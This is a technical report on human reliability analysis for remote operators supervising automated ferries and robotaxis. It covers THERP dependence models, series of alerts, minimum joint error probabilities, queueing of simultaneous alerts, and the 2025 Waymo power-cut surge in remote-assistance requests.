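*Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) reports an experiment on simulated drone collision avoidance that tests how the error bias of an imperfect decision aid affects people's trust in the aid and their use of it. Such aids can err towards false alarms or towards missed dangers. "Dependence" in the title means a person's reliance on the aid, not a connection between two errors. Estimating dependence between alerts would require knowing how the response to each alert varied with the alerts before it, which average trust over a session does not show.

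It is also unclear how far distrust spreads across a fleet. After false alerts from ferry A, the operator may doubt only that ferry, perhaps blaming a dirty camera. If the operator instead blames the software that all the ferries use, the HEP for alerts from ferry B will rise too.

### After a long period without faults

An operator can also become less watchful because the automation has worked well, which researchers call complacency. This mainly affects takeovers, because no alert prompts the operator to look.

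The mechanism can be as simple as looking less often. Suppose a hazard becomes visible 60 seconds before a collision and the operator needs 20 seconds to act. The operator must then look at the right ferry within the first 40 seconds. The table assumes that hazards appear at random times and that the operator always recognises one on looking:

| Time between looks at each ferry | Probability of looking too late |
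|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 0 |
| 60 seconds | 0.33 |
| 120 seconds | 0.67 |

If months of good performance lead the operator to look every two minutes instead of every 40 seconds, the human error probability (HEP) rises from 0 to 0.67 without any earlier failure. The operator may have handled the last alert perfectly, days before.

Records from road vehicles show roughly how long such quiet periods can be. Mutzenich and colleagues report that Waymo's test cars in California drove 1.45 million miles in 2019 and handed control to a human 110 times, or once every 13,182 miles. At that rate, someone supervising ten cars that average 20 miles an hour would see a handover about every 66 hours of operation. This is only a rough guide, because the figures are several years old, come from a test programme and leave out faults that the automation did not detect.

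Longer monitoring had a minor effect in Veitch and colleagues' ferry experiment, which is evidence against a large decline within half an hour. It is weaker evidence about a decline over weeks. Participants were required to keep monitoring the screens, which may have prevented them from forming a habit of looking less often.

A first miss may make a complacent operator less likely to miss the next failure, which is the opposite of what THERP assumes. If the operator discovers that a ferry's automation failed silently, they will probably start checking every ferry more often. In the table, returning to a check every 40 seconds would reduce the HEP from 0.67 to 0. If nobody tells the operator about the miss, they have no reason to change their behaviour.

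A model that adjusts human error probability (HEP) only after a failure leaves out the rise in HEP before the miss and may get the direction of the change after it wrong. Time since the operator last saw a fault would be a better basis for the adjustment than the outcome of the last alert, but the size of the adjustment would have to come from experiments much longer than a typical simulator session.

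### Interruptions and switching between vehicles

In *From desk to field*, Man, Lundh and colleagues (2015) observed four master mariners and an engineer in a prototype shore control centre. The operator's workstation had six dashboards, one for each unmanned ship. In one trial, the operator missed an alarm because of tunnel vision and distraction from multitasking. Participants said, "If there is no audio with the alarm, we probably would miss it". The study recorded no error rates, but it shows how a person can miss an alert because other work holds their attention, even if they made no mistake in that work.

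Switching can delay the operator's response to a second vehicle even after they have finished with the first. The operator has to turn from one set of cameras to another, work out where the second vehicle is and remember what it was doing. If this takes five of the 20 seconds available in the earlier response-time example, the operator has 15 seconds left to respond, and the probability of missing the deadline rises from 0.051 to 0.17.

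In this example, the HEP is 0.17 whether the operator handled the first alert well or badly, so the degree of dependence is zero, even though handling the first alert more than triples the HEP for the second. A failure-only model cannot represent the effect of switching as dependence, so the analyst needs to raise k instead for any alert that follows soon after another. An HEP from a study in which each participant handled one isolated alert would be too low for such an alert.

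An interruption may also cause an error on the interrupted task. If an operator turns briefly to ferry B while guiding ferry A past a moored boat, they may skip a step when they return to ferry A, such as giving control back to the automation. Here the second alert increases the HEP of the first task. THERP's equations model the effect of an earlier task on a later one, so the analyst would have to split the work on ferry A into parts before and after the interruption.

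The NRC's collection of human error data, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, makes a similar distinction. The draft by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, which the NRC released in final form in 2025, puts multitasking, interruption and distraction in one table and dependence between human actions in another. It classes interruption as a performance-influencing factor, the NRC's term for a PSF. This arrangement is sensible for remote supervision too, provided that the analyst applies the factor to successful alerts as well as missed ones.

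### Confusing one vehicle with another

Because of the carryover effect that Man and Persson's mariners described, a correct understanding of ferry A can cause an error on ferry B. For example, an operator who has just steered ferry A safely behind a sailing boat may steer ferry B the same way, even though the boat near ferry B is on the other side.

Suppose the operator carries over the solution from the first ferry with probability c, and that this solution suits the second ferry with probability q. In all other cases, the HEP is k. Then:

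HEP for the second ferry = (1 − c)k + c(1 − q)

With invented values of k = 0.1, c = 0.2 and q = 0.5, the HEP is 0.18, so an earlier success can nearly double the HEP. If the two situations are so alike that the same solution always works, q is 1 and the HEP falls to 0.08, because the same habit now helps the operator, much as practice does.

A failure-only model cannot represent either result because both follow a success, but it can represent an operator who carries over a wrong solution, such as dismissing a real hazard on both ferries as a sensor fault. In that case, the degree of dependence varies with how similar the situations look to the operator and how similar they really are.

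The operator can also understand both ferries' situations correctly but send a command to the wrong ferry. This slip leaves ferry B without the manoeuvre it needs and causes ferry A to make one it does not need. The desk that Man and colleagues tested had a separate dashboard for each ship, all with the same nine panels. This layout could make such a mix-up possible, though they do not report one. If an analyst draws a separate event tree for each vessel, ferry B's tree contains only a failure to act and ferry A's contains no alert. Neither would include the unwanted manoeuvre unless the analyst added it as a separate event.

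### Caution after a noticed error

People often slow down or check their work more carefully after noticing a mistake. If this makes the next error less likely, the dependence is negative. Ulrich and colleagues accept that awareness of an error can improve later performance, but their study focuses on positive dependence. Herberger and Boring's two-pump example illustrates negative dependence but does not measure it.

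The simulator data give little support to the idea that an error makes people much more careful on the next step. If it had done so for Ulrich and colleagues' students, they would have made more errors after a success than after an error. The correlations were slightly in the opposite direction. However, the students may not have noticed many of their errors, in which case they had no reason to become more careful.

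Yang and Park's method could not have found negative dependence, because it sets negative estimates to zero. If an action has a basic HEP of 0.2, and none of the 20 people who failed the previous action fails this one, the formula gives −0.25, which they would record as zero. Their choice of k also makes any negative estimate tiny before this step. With k = 0.001, the formula cannot give a value below −0.001, however careful people become.

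Caution does not always reduce the HEP. If the operator in the response-time example takes 12 seconds instead of 10 to check each decision, the probability of missing the 20-second deadline rises from 0.051 to 0.11. The extra time may prevent wrong manoeuvres, so the net effect depends on whether lateness or misjudgement causes more failures. With a minute available, careful checking would be much less likely to make the operator late.

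A competing prediction for people who handle several tasks at once is that noticing an error makes an immediate second error more likely, because the first error draws attention and may leave less for everything else. For example, an operator who realises that ferry A has nearly hit a boat may keep watching ferry A when ferry B needs help.

Both predictions could be right at different times. Suppose the usual HEP is 0.1, and that after a noticed miss it rises to 0.3 for 20 seconds, then falls to 0.05 for several minutes while the operator is being careful. If a fifth of the next alerts arrive in the first 20 seconds and the rest arrive in the careful period, the average HEP is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.1. This equals the usual HEP, so a study that ignored timing would find no dependence.

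A failure-only model can represent caution if *a* can be negative and change with time, and if the model distinguishes noticed misses from unnoticed ones. THERP does none of this. A simulator study could collect the necessary data by recording the time of each alert and asking operators afterwards which errors they had noticed.

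## A series of alerts: one miss, several misses, all missed

An operator usually receives far more than two alerts in a shift. An analyst can extend THERP's equations to a longer series by applying them again at each new alert. If the operator missed the last alert, the HEP for the next is a + (1 − a)k. If the operator handled it, the HEP is (1 − a)k. The next HEP depends only on the outcome of the last alert, so the series is a two-state Markov chain.

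The calculations for series of alerts below are original illustrations based on THERP's equations. Unless stated otherwise, they use the same basic HEP, k = 0.01, for every alert.

### Three alerts

To miss all of n alerts, the operator must miss the first, with probability k, and then miss each of the others straight after a miss:

P(all n missed) = k × [a + (1 − a)k]ⁿ⁻¹

The probability of missing at least one is 1 minus the probability of handling them all:

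P(at least one missed) = 1 − (1 − k) × [1 − (1 − a)k]ⁿ⁻¹

For three alerts, the results are:

| Level of dependence | All three missed | At least two missed | At least one missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.000001 | 0.0003 | 0.0297 |
| Low | 0.000035 | 0.0012 | 0.0287 |
| Moderate | 0.00023 | 0.0029 | 0.0269 |
| High | 0.0026 | 0.0076 | 0.0199 |
| Complete | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

As with pairs of alerts, dependence clusters the misses without changing their expected number, which is 0.03 in every row.

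Suppose all three alerts come from one ferry, which repeats its warning as a boat approaches, and responding to any one of them would prevent the collision. Harm then requires all three to be missed, as at an AND gate, and is about 2,500 times as likely with high dependence as with zero dependence. Each repeat divides the probability of harm by 100 with zero dependence, but only about halves it with high dependence. Reducing the probability to one in a million takes three alerts with zero dependence, five with low dependence and 15 with high dependence.

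If the alerts come from three ferries and each miss harms a different one, the average number of harmed ferries is 0.03 at every level of dependence. High dependence reduces the probability that at least one ferry is harmed from 2.97% to 1.99%, but it makes harm to two or more about 25 times as likely. This matters if the harbour has only one rescue boat.

The average stays the same only if the alerts are equally difficult. Swain and Guttmann give an example with three tasks whose basic HEPs are 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001. At high dependence, the probability of failing all three is about 0.01 if the hardest task comes first and 0.0003 if it comes last. The expected number of failures is 0.061 if the tasks are independent. High dependence raises it to 0.096 if the hardest task comes first, because failures on that task carry over to the easier ones, and lowers it to 0.034 if the hardest task comes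 last.

The same clustering appears over a whole shift of 300 equally difficult alerts. The operator misses three on average at any level of dependence. If the misses are independent, about 5% of shifts have no misses. At the high level of dependence, 22% have none, and the misses on the other shifts tend to come in runs averaging two misses.

### When a success does not lower the next HEP

THERP's model raises the HEP after a failure and lowers it after a success, but many analysts count only the increase. *Dependencies in HRA* (He, Andersson and colleagues, 2016), a review of methods and practice written for the owners of Nordic nuclear plants, describes this as common industry practice. It also cites joint fire guidance from the US regulator and EPRI, which treats a human failure event as independent of a success immediately before it. Under this rule, a miss raises the next HEP to a +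 (1 − a)k, but a success returns it to k instead of lowering it to (1 − a)k.

For three alerts at the high level, the rule has these effects:

| | Zero dependence | Full THERP model | One-sided rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three missed | 0.000001 | 0.0026 | 0.0026 |
| At least one missed | 0.0297 | 0.0199 | 0.0297 |
| Expected number of misses | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.042 |

The probability of missing all three is the same as in the full model, because no success occurs along that path. This explains why the shortcut does little damage in a nuclear analysis that looks for combinations of failures. It does more damage when every miss counts. The average HEP keeps rising through the series and approaches:

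average HEP = k / (1 − a(1 − k))

With k = 0.01 and high dependence, the average HEP is 0.0198, so an operator with 300 alerts would miss about six, compared with three under the full model. Complete dependence gives an absurd result, because an operator who missed one alert would miss every later one, and the average HEP would approach 1.

Whether the rise is justified depends on where k comes from. Suppose researchers measure it by giving each participant one isolated alert. If a success leaves an operator in the same state as those participants, while a miss leaves the operator with less time or composure, operators really will miss more than 1% of alerts over a shift, and the one-sided rule is correct.

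If k comes from the records of working shifts, the rule counts the effect of misses twice, because the recorded average of 0.01 already includes alerts that followed a miss. At the high level, the rule would predict almost twice as many misses as the company recorded. To match the records, the analyst would have to start from a basic HEP of about 0.005, which is almost exactly what the full model gives after a success. The two versions therefore differ mainly in whether k is the average HEP or the HEP of an operator who has not just missed anything.

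The rule also suits direct dependence better than indirect dependence, under which a success should lower the HEP slightly.

### Does only the last outcome count?

Swain and Guttmann concede that it is "not entirely valid" to ignore everything before the preceding task. They ignore it anyway because they consider the preceding task the main influence, and because basic HEPs are too uncertain to justify anything more elaborate. This simplification is reasonable for two or three tasks, but the resulting error can become very large in a longer series.

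Suppose one miss in five occurs because someone has left the alarm muted, and it stays muted. The other four are momentary lapses that do not affect the next alert. With an overall HEP of 0.01, the alarm is muted with probability 0.002. The probability of missing two alerts in a row is 0.00206, so the conditional HEP after one miss is 0.206. The table compares the correct probabilities for longer series with those from a Markov chain that uses this conditional HEP:

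| Alerts, all missed | Correct probability | Markov chain |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.0021 | 0.0021 |
| Three | 0.0020 | 0.0004 |
| Ten | 0.0020 | 0.000000007 |

The chain fits pairs of alerts perfectly but underestimates the probability of ten misses by a factor of about 300,000. It treats each further miss as a chance event, but after two or three misses the alarm is almost certainly muted, and repeating the alert has no effect.

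A successful response between two misses can justify treating the second miss as independent of the first. In this example, the success proves that the alarm is on. He et al. accept an intervening success as grounds for assuming independence because it may show that the operators have abandoned a mistaken idea. But it is much weaker evidence that an operator isn't tired. In the earlier example of rested and tired shifts, a miss raises the HEP to 0.0325, and handling the next alert lowers it only to 0.0319. An operator who succeeds with ferry B may also still hold a false belief about ferry A.

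The chain counts alerts and ignores the time between them, so it gives a gap of 20 seconds and a gap of six hours the same degree of dependence. An analyst could reduce the value of a as the gap lengthens. If a is 0.5 immediately after a miss and halves every ten minutes, the conditional HEP falls from 0.505 to 0.26 after ten minutes and 0.018 after an hour. This rate is invented for illustration, and a real one should depend on the cause of the miss. Swain and Guttmann illustrate this with a man who checks his own tax return. If he waits 24 hours, he will have forgotten his calculations, so they assume zero dependence for arithmetic errors. If he misread an ambiguous instruction, he will probably misread it again the next day, so they assume high or complete dependence. An operator who misunderstands what an alert means could likewise repeat the error after a night's sleep.

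Operators do not learn of every miss. For direct effects such as worry or extra care, the model should therefore use the last outcome the operator knows about, which may be a success several alerts earlier.

Repeated misses can make the next one more likely, as in Swain and Guttmann's model of daily inspection rounds. They estimate that an inspector who walks past a wrongly set valve has a 0.9 probability of overlooking it on the first day. If the inspector keeps missing it, the probability rises to 0.95, 0.975 and 0.99 on the next three days, and to 0.999 from the fifth day, because the memory of the correct position fades while the wrong one becomes familiar. By these estimates, there is an 80% chance that the error goes unnoticed through 30 daily rounds, compared with 4% if the probability stayed at 0.9. The estimates rest on laboratory studies of word recognition and a good deal of judgement,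 but a warning light that has been on for a week on a ferry's panel could become familiar in the same way.

By contrast, He and colleagues describe a nuclear simulator scenario in which crews recovered from an early failure. It comes from the International HRA Empirical Study, which compared analysts' predictions with the performance of real crews. The crews had lost the normal water supply to the steam generators and needed to start emergency cooling. Every crew that failed to start it before the steam generators dried out started it later, before the reactor core would have been damaged. By then they had more time, clearer signs that an instrument was unreliable and fewer competing tasks. Most of the analysts had used a model based on THERP and predicted too many second failures. He and colleagues call the scenario a special case, but it shows why an analyst should ask whether a repeated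 alert adds information, for example by naming the approaching boat and displaying the right camera view, or only repeats the same beep.

### Minimum values for joint HEPs

At zero dependence, the calculated probability of missing all three alerts in a series is one in a million. Even at the high level of dependence, the chain gives a probability of about 10⁻⁹¹ for missing all 300 alerts in a shift. That figure is not credible, because an operator might collapse or a power cut might shut down the desk.

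Nuclear analysts often deal with such results by setting a minimum for the joint HEP, the probability that people fail every task in a combination. In its 2005 guide to good practice, the NRC suggested a floor of 0.00001 for all the human failures in one accident sequence, unless the analyst can justify less. Its reasoning was that nobody can rule out events such as a heart attack. He and colleagues list similar limits from other sources:

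| Source | Limit |
|---|---|
| Swiss nuclear regulator | 0.00001, or 0.000001 if an emergency team supports the actions |
| THERP | Reconsider dependence if two related tasks by one person have a joint HEP as low as 0.00001 |
| UK approach | 0.0001 for one operator and 0.00001 for a team, or less if they have many hours |

The UK limit for one operator seems the closest match for a lone person at a desk. It would replace the results for three missed alerts at zero and low dependence, but not at moderate or high dependence.

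*Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* (Presley, Parry and colleagues, 2016) sets out the case for and against a floor on these probabilities in probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the model of the whole plant. Software usually discards combinations whose probability falls below a cut-off, so an analyst who wrongly assumes the errors are independent may never see an important combination. A floor keeps it visible, and also allows for uneven quality in dependence assessments and for influences the methods omit, such as illness or a poor safety culture.

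The main objection to a floor is that it distorts comparisons. A scenario with two or three chances to recover can receive the same value as one with four or five. For the ferry, an analyst using a floor might give no credit for a fourth or fifth alert, even if it brought new information. A floor also doesn't help the analyst find ways to make the operator more reliable, and it can greatly increase computing time. Presley and colleagues add that neither 0.00001 nor the commonly used 0.000001 has a particular technical basis. They recommend calculating the risk without a floor, then adding one to see whether the decision would change. If it would, the analyst should examine the scenarios responsible instead of relying on an arbitrary number.

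Using a floor can also make a model count one cause several times. In an example from Presley and colleagues, the model assigns the minimum of 0.00001 to each of two combinations of failures and adds them to get 0.00002. If the same heart attack accounts for both, the correct total is 0.00001.

This problem grows with the number of alerts. Suppose a fleet has 100 encounters with other boats in a shift, and an encounter leads to a collision only if the operator misses three alerts. If a floor of 0.00001 applies separately to each encounter, the floor alone gives a probability of about 0.001 of at least one collision. Now suppose the floor represents an illness that disables the operator for a whole shift, once in 100,000 shifts, and nobody notices. The probability of at least one collision is then 0.00001, a hundredth as large. The expected number of collisions per shift is 0.001 in both cases,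 but the illness causes all 100 in the same shift. Separate floors therefore overstate how often a shift has any collisions and hide the possibility of a shift with many.

One solution is to model the shared cause as a separate event. *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026) describes EPRI's latest dependence method, which does this in two ways. Where several actions could fail for the same reason, the analyst adds a single event that makes all of them fail. A second event represents everything the analysis has left out and acts as the floor. The 2024 US standard for nuclear risk models requires a value for this floor. Because the second event is the same wherever it appears in the fault tree, the model can count it once.

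In a worked example, seven actions protect the seals of a reactor's coolant pumps, with HEPs from 0.00057 to 0.035. If the failures were independent, the probability of all seven would be about 10⁻¹⁶. Thornsbury and colleagues instead estimate a probability of 0.0005 that the crew concentrates on the wrong problem and neglects the seals altogether. Similarly, the muted alarm is a single cause that makes the operator miss every alert, however many there are. The figure of 0.0005 is a recommended value for nuclear crews with less than an hour to recover, so it should not transfer directly to a lone operator with 20 seconds. Peer reviewers in April 2026 found no fundamental flaw in the method but asked for more documentation of how analysts identify the groups.

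When an operator handles hundreds of alerts a shift, it makes more sense to estimate how often the operator becomes incapacitated and how long this goes unnoticed than to set a minimum probability for every combination of missed alerts. With 300 alerts spread over eight hours, an operator who is unconscious for ten minutes misses about six. If an alarm sounded whenever the operator failed to press a button every two minutes, and a replacement took over at once, about one alert would be missed.

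## Alerts that arrive together

In the previous calculations, alerts came one at a time. When alerts overlap, an operator can miss the second because they are still busy with the first, even if they are handling it perfectly. The chance of this depends on how long the first task takes. THERP's equations cannot represent this, because the only information they use about the first task is whether it failed.

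Suppose an alert from ferry A takes three minutes on average to resolve. The durations follow an exponential distribution, with many short tasks and a few long ones. The operator starts on ferry A at once. Ferry B sends an alert 30 seconds later, and the operator has to start on it within 20 seconds. The probability that ferry A still occupies the operator after those 50 seconds is e^(−50/180), or 0.76. If ferry B's basic HEP is 0.1, its HEP while the operator is handling ferry A well is:

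0.76 + 0.24 × 0.1 = 0.78

An operator who never noticed ferry A's alert is free to answer ferry B, with an HEP of 0.1. The HEP after a failure minus the HEP after a success is therefore −0.68, a strong negative dependence. An analyst who assumed high dependence would be wrong in both directions, with an HEP of 0.55 instead of 0.1 after the miss and 0.05 instead of 0.78 after the success. (If the operator notices the miss and tries to repair the damage, that takes time too, and ferry B has to wait in both cases.)

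### One operator and 20 vehicles

Queueing theory can estimate how often this happens over a shift. Suppose one operator looks after 20 vehicles, each vehicle sends an alert every two hours on average, and each alert takes three minutes. That makes ten alerts and 30 minutes of work an hour, so the operator is busy half the time. If the alerts arrive independently and the operator takes them in order, the probability that an alert waits longer than a time t is:

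P(wait > t) = ρ × e^(−(1 − ρ)t/s)

Here ρ is the fraction of time the operator is busy and s is the average handling time. With ρ = 0.5, s = 3 minutes and t = 1 minute, the probability is 0.42. It falls only slightly, to 0.41, if every alert takes exactly three minutes to handle, and to 0.38 if the calculation accounts for vehicles sending no new alerts while they wait for help.

An operator who is idle for half the shift may seem to have plenty of time to spare, but waits grow much faster than workload:

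| Handling time per alert | Operator busy | Average wait | Alerts that wait over a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 17% | 12 seconds | 7% |
| 2 minutes | 33% | 1 minute | 24% |
| 3 minutes | 50% | 3 minutes | 42% |
| 4 minutes | 67% | 8 minutes | 61% |
| 5 minutes | 83% | 25 minutes | 81% |

At six minutes per alert, the work would fill the whole hour and the queue would grow without limit.

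### Deadlines and safe stops

The time limits in the ferry experiment were 20 and 60 seconds, so a one-minute wait would use up even the longer one. Hickert, Li and Wu (2021), in *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, model remote supervisors who take over automated cars as they merge into motorway traffic, and allow only 5 to 8 seconds for the takeover. A later simulation by Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024), in *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, uses five seconds, citing a review of 129 studies in which more than 80% of the average takeover times were shorter than that. But a supervisor must be free to begin the takeover, and 49% of the alerts in the 20-vehicle example would wait longer than five seconds.

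Alerts that expire also drop out of the queue, which leaves the operator with less work. If the operator has to start within 20 seconds or not at all, 31% of alerts expire. With a 60-second limit, 27% do. For the 20-second limit and a basic HEP of 0.1, the overall HEP is then:

0.31 + 0.69 × 0.1 = 0.38

This has the same form as THERP's general equation, with the probability that the alert expires in place of *a*, but it applies to every alert, whatever happened to the one before it.

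When vehicles can stop safely, most of these misses become delays. The operator eventually answers every alert, and the HEP may stay close to 0.1. But on average, one of the 20 vehicles is stopped at any moment, waiting for help or receiving it.

Whether that is acceptable depends on where it stops. A ferry that holds its position in the middle of a canal may still be in the path of a boat. Similarly, Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car that pauses in an active traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3 of SAE J3016, which relies on a person to take over, rather than level 4, which does not.

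### Rushing, switching and dropping a task

The queue model assumes that the operator always works at the same speed and on one thing at a time. An operator who sees three vehicles waiting will probably hurry. Suppose hurrying cuts the handling time from three minutes to two, but a fifth of the hurried answers are wrong and the vehicle has to send another alert. The average time from a vehicle's first alert to a correct answer still falls, from 6 minutes to 4.3. Rushing looks worthwhile if a wrong answer only wastes time, but it could be disastrous if a wrong answer sends a car into a junction.

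Switching has the opposite effect. In the field trials mentioned earlier, operators needed about 29 seconds to understand the situation even when the vehicle specified its problem. If the three minutes do not already include this, adding it raises the average wait from three minutes to nearly five.

An operator can also interrupt one task for a more urgent one. If one alert in ten is urgent and the operator always interrupts other work for it, an urgent alert has to wait behind another urgent one only 5% of the time, compared with a 50% chance of waiting otherwise. However, vehicles with less urgent alerts wait longer, and the operator may forget to return to them. The operator must also be able to leave the first task safely, which is hardly possible while steering a car.

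### Estimates for whole fleets

Grabbe and colleagues approach the same problem through availability, the fraction of time for which something is able to do its job. If someone has to monitor the vehicles permanently, a vehicle can run only when both it and its operator are available:

availability of the system = availability of the vehicle × availability of the operator

A vehicle that works 99% of the time would be available only 49.5% of the time if its operator were busy elsewhere half the time. Grabbe and colleagues conclude that the other vehicles can keep running during an intervention only if another operator is free to take over either the intervention or the monitoring.

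Their example of a system that fails every 14 minutes uses a formula for the mean time between failures:

mean time between failures = 1 / (1/V + 1/O + R/(V × O))

V is the average time between vehicle failures (20 minutes), O is the time between operator failures (60 minutes) and R is the repair time (5 minutes). The first two terms alone give 15 minutes, and the third lowers this to 14. This seems too pessimistic, because the operator's error probability covers only the handling of vehicle failures, so each operator failure happens during a vehicle failure that the formula has already counted. It would be more accurate to say that the vehicle stops every 20 minutes and that the operator fails to fix the problem about once an hour.

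In another way, the example is too optimistic, because it includes only one vehicle. Such a vehicle would occupy the operator for 5 minutes in every 25, so five would take up all the operator's time even if their problems never overlapped. Grabbe and colleagues mention two companies, Ottopia and Einride, that assume one operator can be responsible for ten vehicles, which would have to need help much less often.

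Estimates for very large fleets look far better. Goodall (2020), in *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles*, expects companies to share operators between vehicles, because replacing each driver in a car with one remote operator would save money only through lower wages. According to Grabbe and colleagues, he uses a queueing model to find how many operators are needed to keep the chance that none is free below the chance that an ordinary driver is medically incapacitated. With one request every 17,847 km, a rate taken from Waymo, and one to ten minutes per request, fewer than 400 operators could replace 3.9 million Uber drivers.

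The figure depends heavily on the rate of requests. Hickert and colleagues cite press reports that Cruise's robotaxis in San Francisco triggered a remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles, a rate thousands of times as high. The two rates probably measure different things, because test drivers take over for reasons other than a request for advice. Better figures are hard to find; according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), seven companies answered a US senator's questions about remote assistance, but none disclosed how often its assistants intervene.

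A team that small would also be enough only if requests arrived more or less independently. If one in a thousand of those 3.9 million vehicles requested help at the same moment, 400 operators would face 3,900 requests. If each request took ten minutes, the last vehicle would wait an hour and a half.

### Alerts with a common cause

The same thing can happen to a single operator. If ten of the 20 vehicles send an alert at the same time and each alert takes three minutes to handle, the last one waits 27 minutes and the average wait is 13.5 minutes. Suppose this happens once an hour and no other alerts arrive. The operator's workload is still 30 minutes an hour, but 90% of alerts wait longer than a minute, compared with 41% when they arrive independently. An analyst who knew only the average number of alerts could not distinguish the two cases.

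Grabbe and colleagues warn that planning for workload peaks requires knowing whether faults on different vehicles are independent. They give convoys and large-scale weather as cases where faults could come in chains or accumulate. Vehicles in a convoy meet the same obstacle in turn, and fog can affect a whole harbour within minutes.

The best-documented surge in a deployed fleet happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) described the effect on its robotaxis in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to a remote assistance agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer.

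The first signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm the number of requests rose far above normal and replies took longer than usual. Some cars stood still at dark intersections while they waited. Waymo suspended its passenger service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and the fleet made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these, the car eventually continued by itself. According to the filing, some stops were caused by congestion or other drivers' behaviour rather than dark signals. The filing doesn't include the number of requests or the waiting times, so nobody outside the company can calculate how overloaded the agents were.

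The delay of several hours before the trouble began is at least consistent with a queue. In the table above, raising the workload from 17% to 33% adds less than a minute to the average wait, while raising it from 67% to 83% adds 17 minutes. Stationary cars may also have created more demands. Waymo says the stopped cars contributed to congestion and that congestion caused some of the stops. Smith noticed in images of the scene that some robotaxis were blocking others, so an agent might have had to free one car before a correct answer to another could help.

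KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo told a city hearing in March that the volume of assistance requests was the main reason for the stoppages. Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, who saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and called the event an "operational management failure". Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith speculated that lost communications or a poor system for sorting requests could have contributed. Waymo's account makes overload the most likely cause, but does not show whether better sorting would have shortened the delays. None of these accounts attributes the delays to mistakes by individual agents, so an analyst whose HRA covered only human errors could have judged every agent reliable and still missed the event.

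The delays caused harm even though the cars had stopped. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In one, a stationary Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, perhaps because refusing new passengers does little to free cars that are already stuck. The agency cautions that its records cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

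The surge also affected a different task, answering Waymo's hotline for first responders. Emergency dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo blamed the surge in assistance requests for slow answers on the hotline as well as slow replies to cars. A dispatcher's call about a blocked ambulance was probably more urgent than most of the requests, but the same event delayed it.

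### How shared software links alerts

Ordinary requests have unrelated causes, such as a delivery van in one street and a fallen branch in another. On 20 December, hundreds of cars met the same kind of problem and applied the same rule. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked during smaller power cuts. The rule was safe for each car separately, but nobody had adjusted it for a fleet of that size, so it could overload the agents even if every car worked correctly.

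The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo has not published how often they asked for confirmation, but agents would have received about 140 requests if the cars had asked at 2% of those crossings, and about 700 at 10%. The number of requests can depend heavily on a single setting because every car shares it, whereas human drivers each decide for themselves whether to hesitate at a dark signal.

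Shared software also makes the problem easier to correct. Waymo says it can now mark a region as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests. It has added an internal warning for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The company's director of product management said that cars in such a region no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark signals (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026).

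This should prevent another such surge, but it also removes a human check. If the software misjudges a certain kind of dark intersection, every car could make the same mistake there without sending an alert. The analyst then has to weigh many delayed answers against errors that no operator can catch. The risk model should also treat a power cut as one initiating event for the whole fleet, because calculating the risk separately for each car would make simultaneous requests seem extremely unlikely.

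### Reducing simultaneous demands

The merging model by Hickert and colleagues shows how much a small team gains from receiving fewer requests. A car that needs supervision during a merge cannot wait, so it goes unsupervised if all the supervisors are busy. With k supervisors and a workload L (the average number of supervisors that would be busy if every request got one), the fraction of cars that go unsupervised is:

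(Lᵏ/k!) / (1 + L + L²/2! + … + Lᵏ/k!)

With a single supervisor, the fraction of alerts that arrive while the supervisor is busy is L/(1 + L). In the 20-vehicle example L is 0.5, so this would happen to a third of the alerts. Reducing that to 1% without adding supervisors would require each vehicle to send an alert only about once every 100 hours instead of once every two hours.

Hickert, Li and Wu reduce the demand for supervision by calling a supervisor only when two vehicles could both reach the merge point within a few seconds. If the automated cars on the highway share their planned paths, the system doesn't have to consider everywhere they might go, so it calls a supervisor less often. The need falls further if those cars also adjust their driving to let others merge.

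The 2024 simulation tests these ideas with traffic data from 1,097 merge points in three Californian counties. Its cooperative cars make room by moving to an adjacent lane when there is space. The table shows the number of supervisors needed in Los Angeles County over one day if half of the vehicles are automated:

| Who needs a supervisor | Peak | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Every automated car, for its whole trip on the highway | 10,181 | 5,317 |
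| Every merging car | 60 | 20 |
| Only cars with a possible conflict | 48 | 16.2 |
| The same, with cars that share their paths | 41 | 11.5 |
| The same, with cars that also make room | 36 | 11.3 |

Most of the saving comes from supervising merges instead of whole trips. Making room hardly changes the average here but lowers the peak, which matters more for staffing because it is about three times the average. But in San Bernardino County, with the same share of automated cars, adding it to path sharing raised the peak from 27 to 33.

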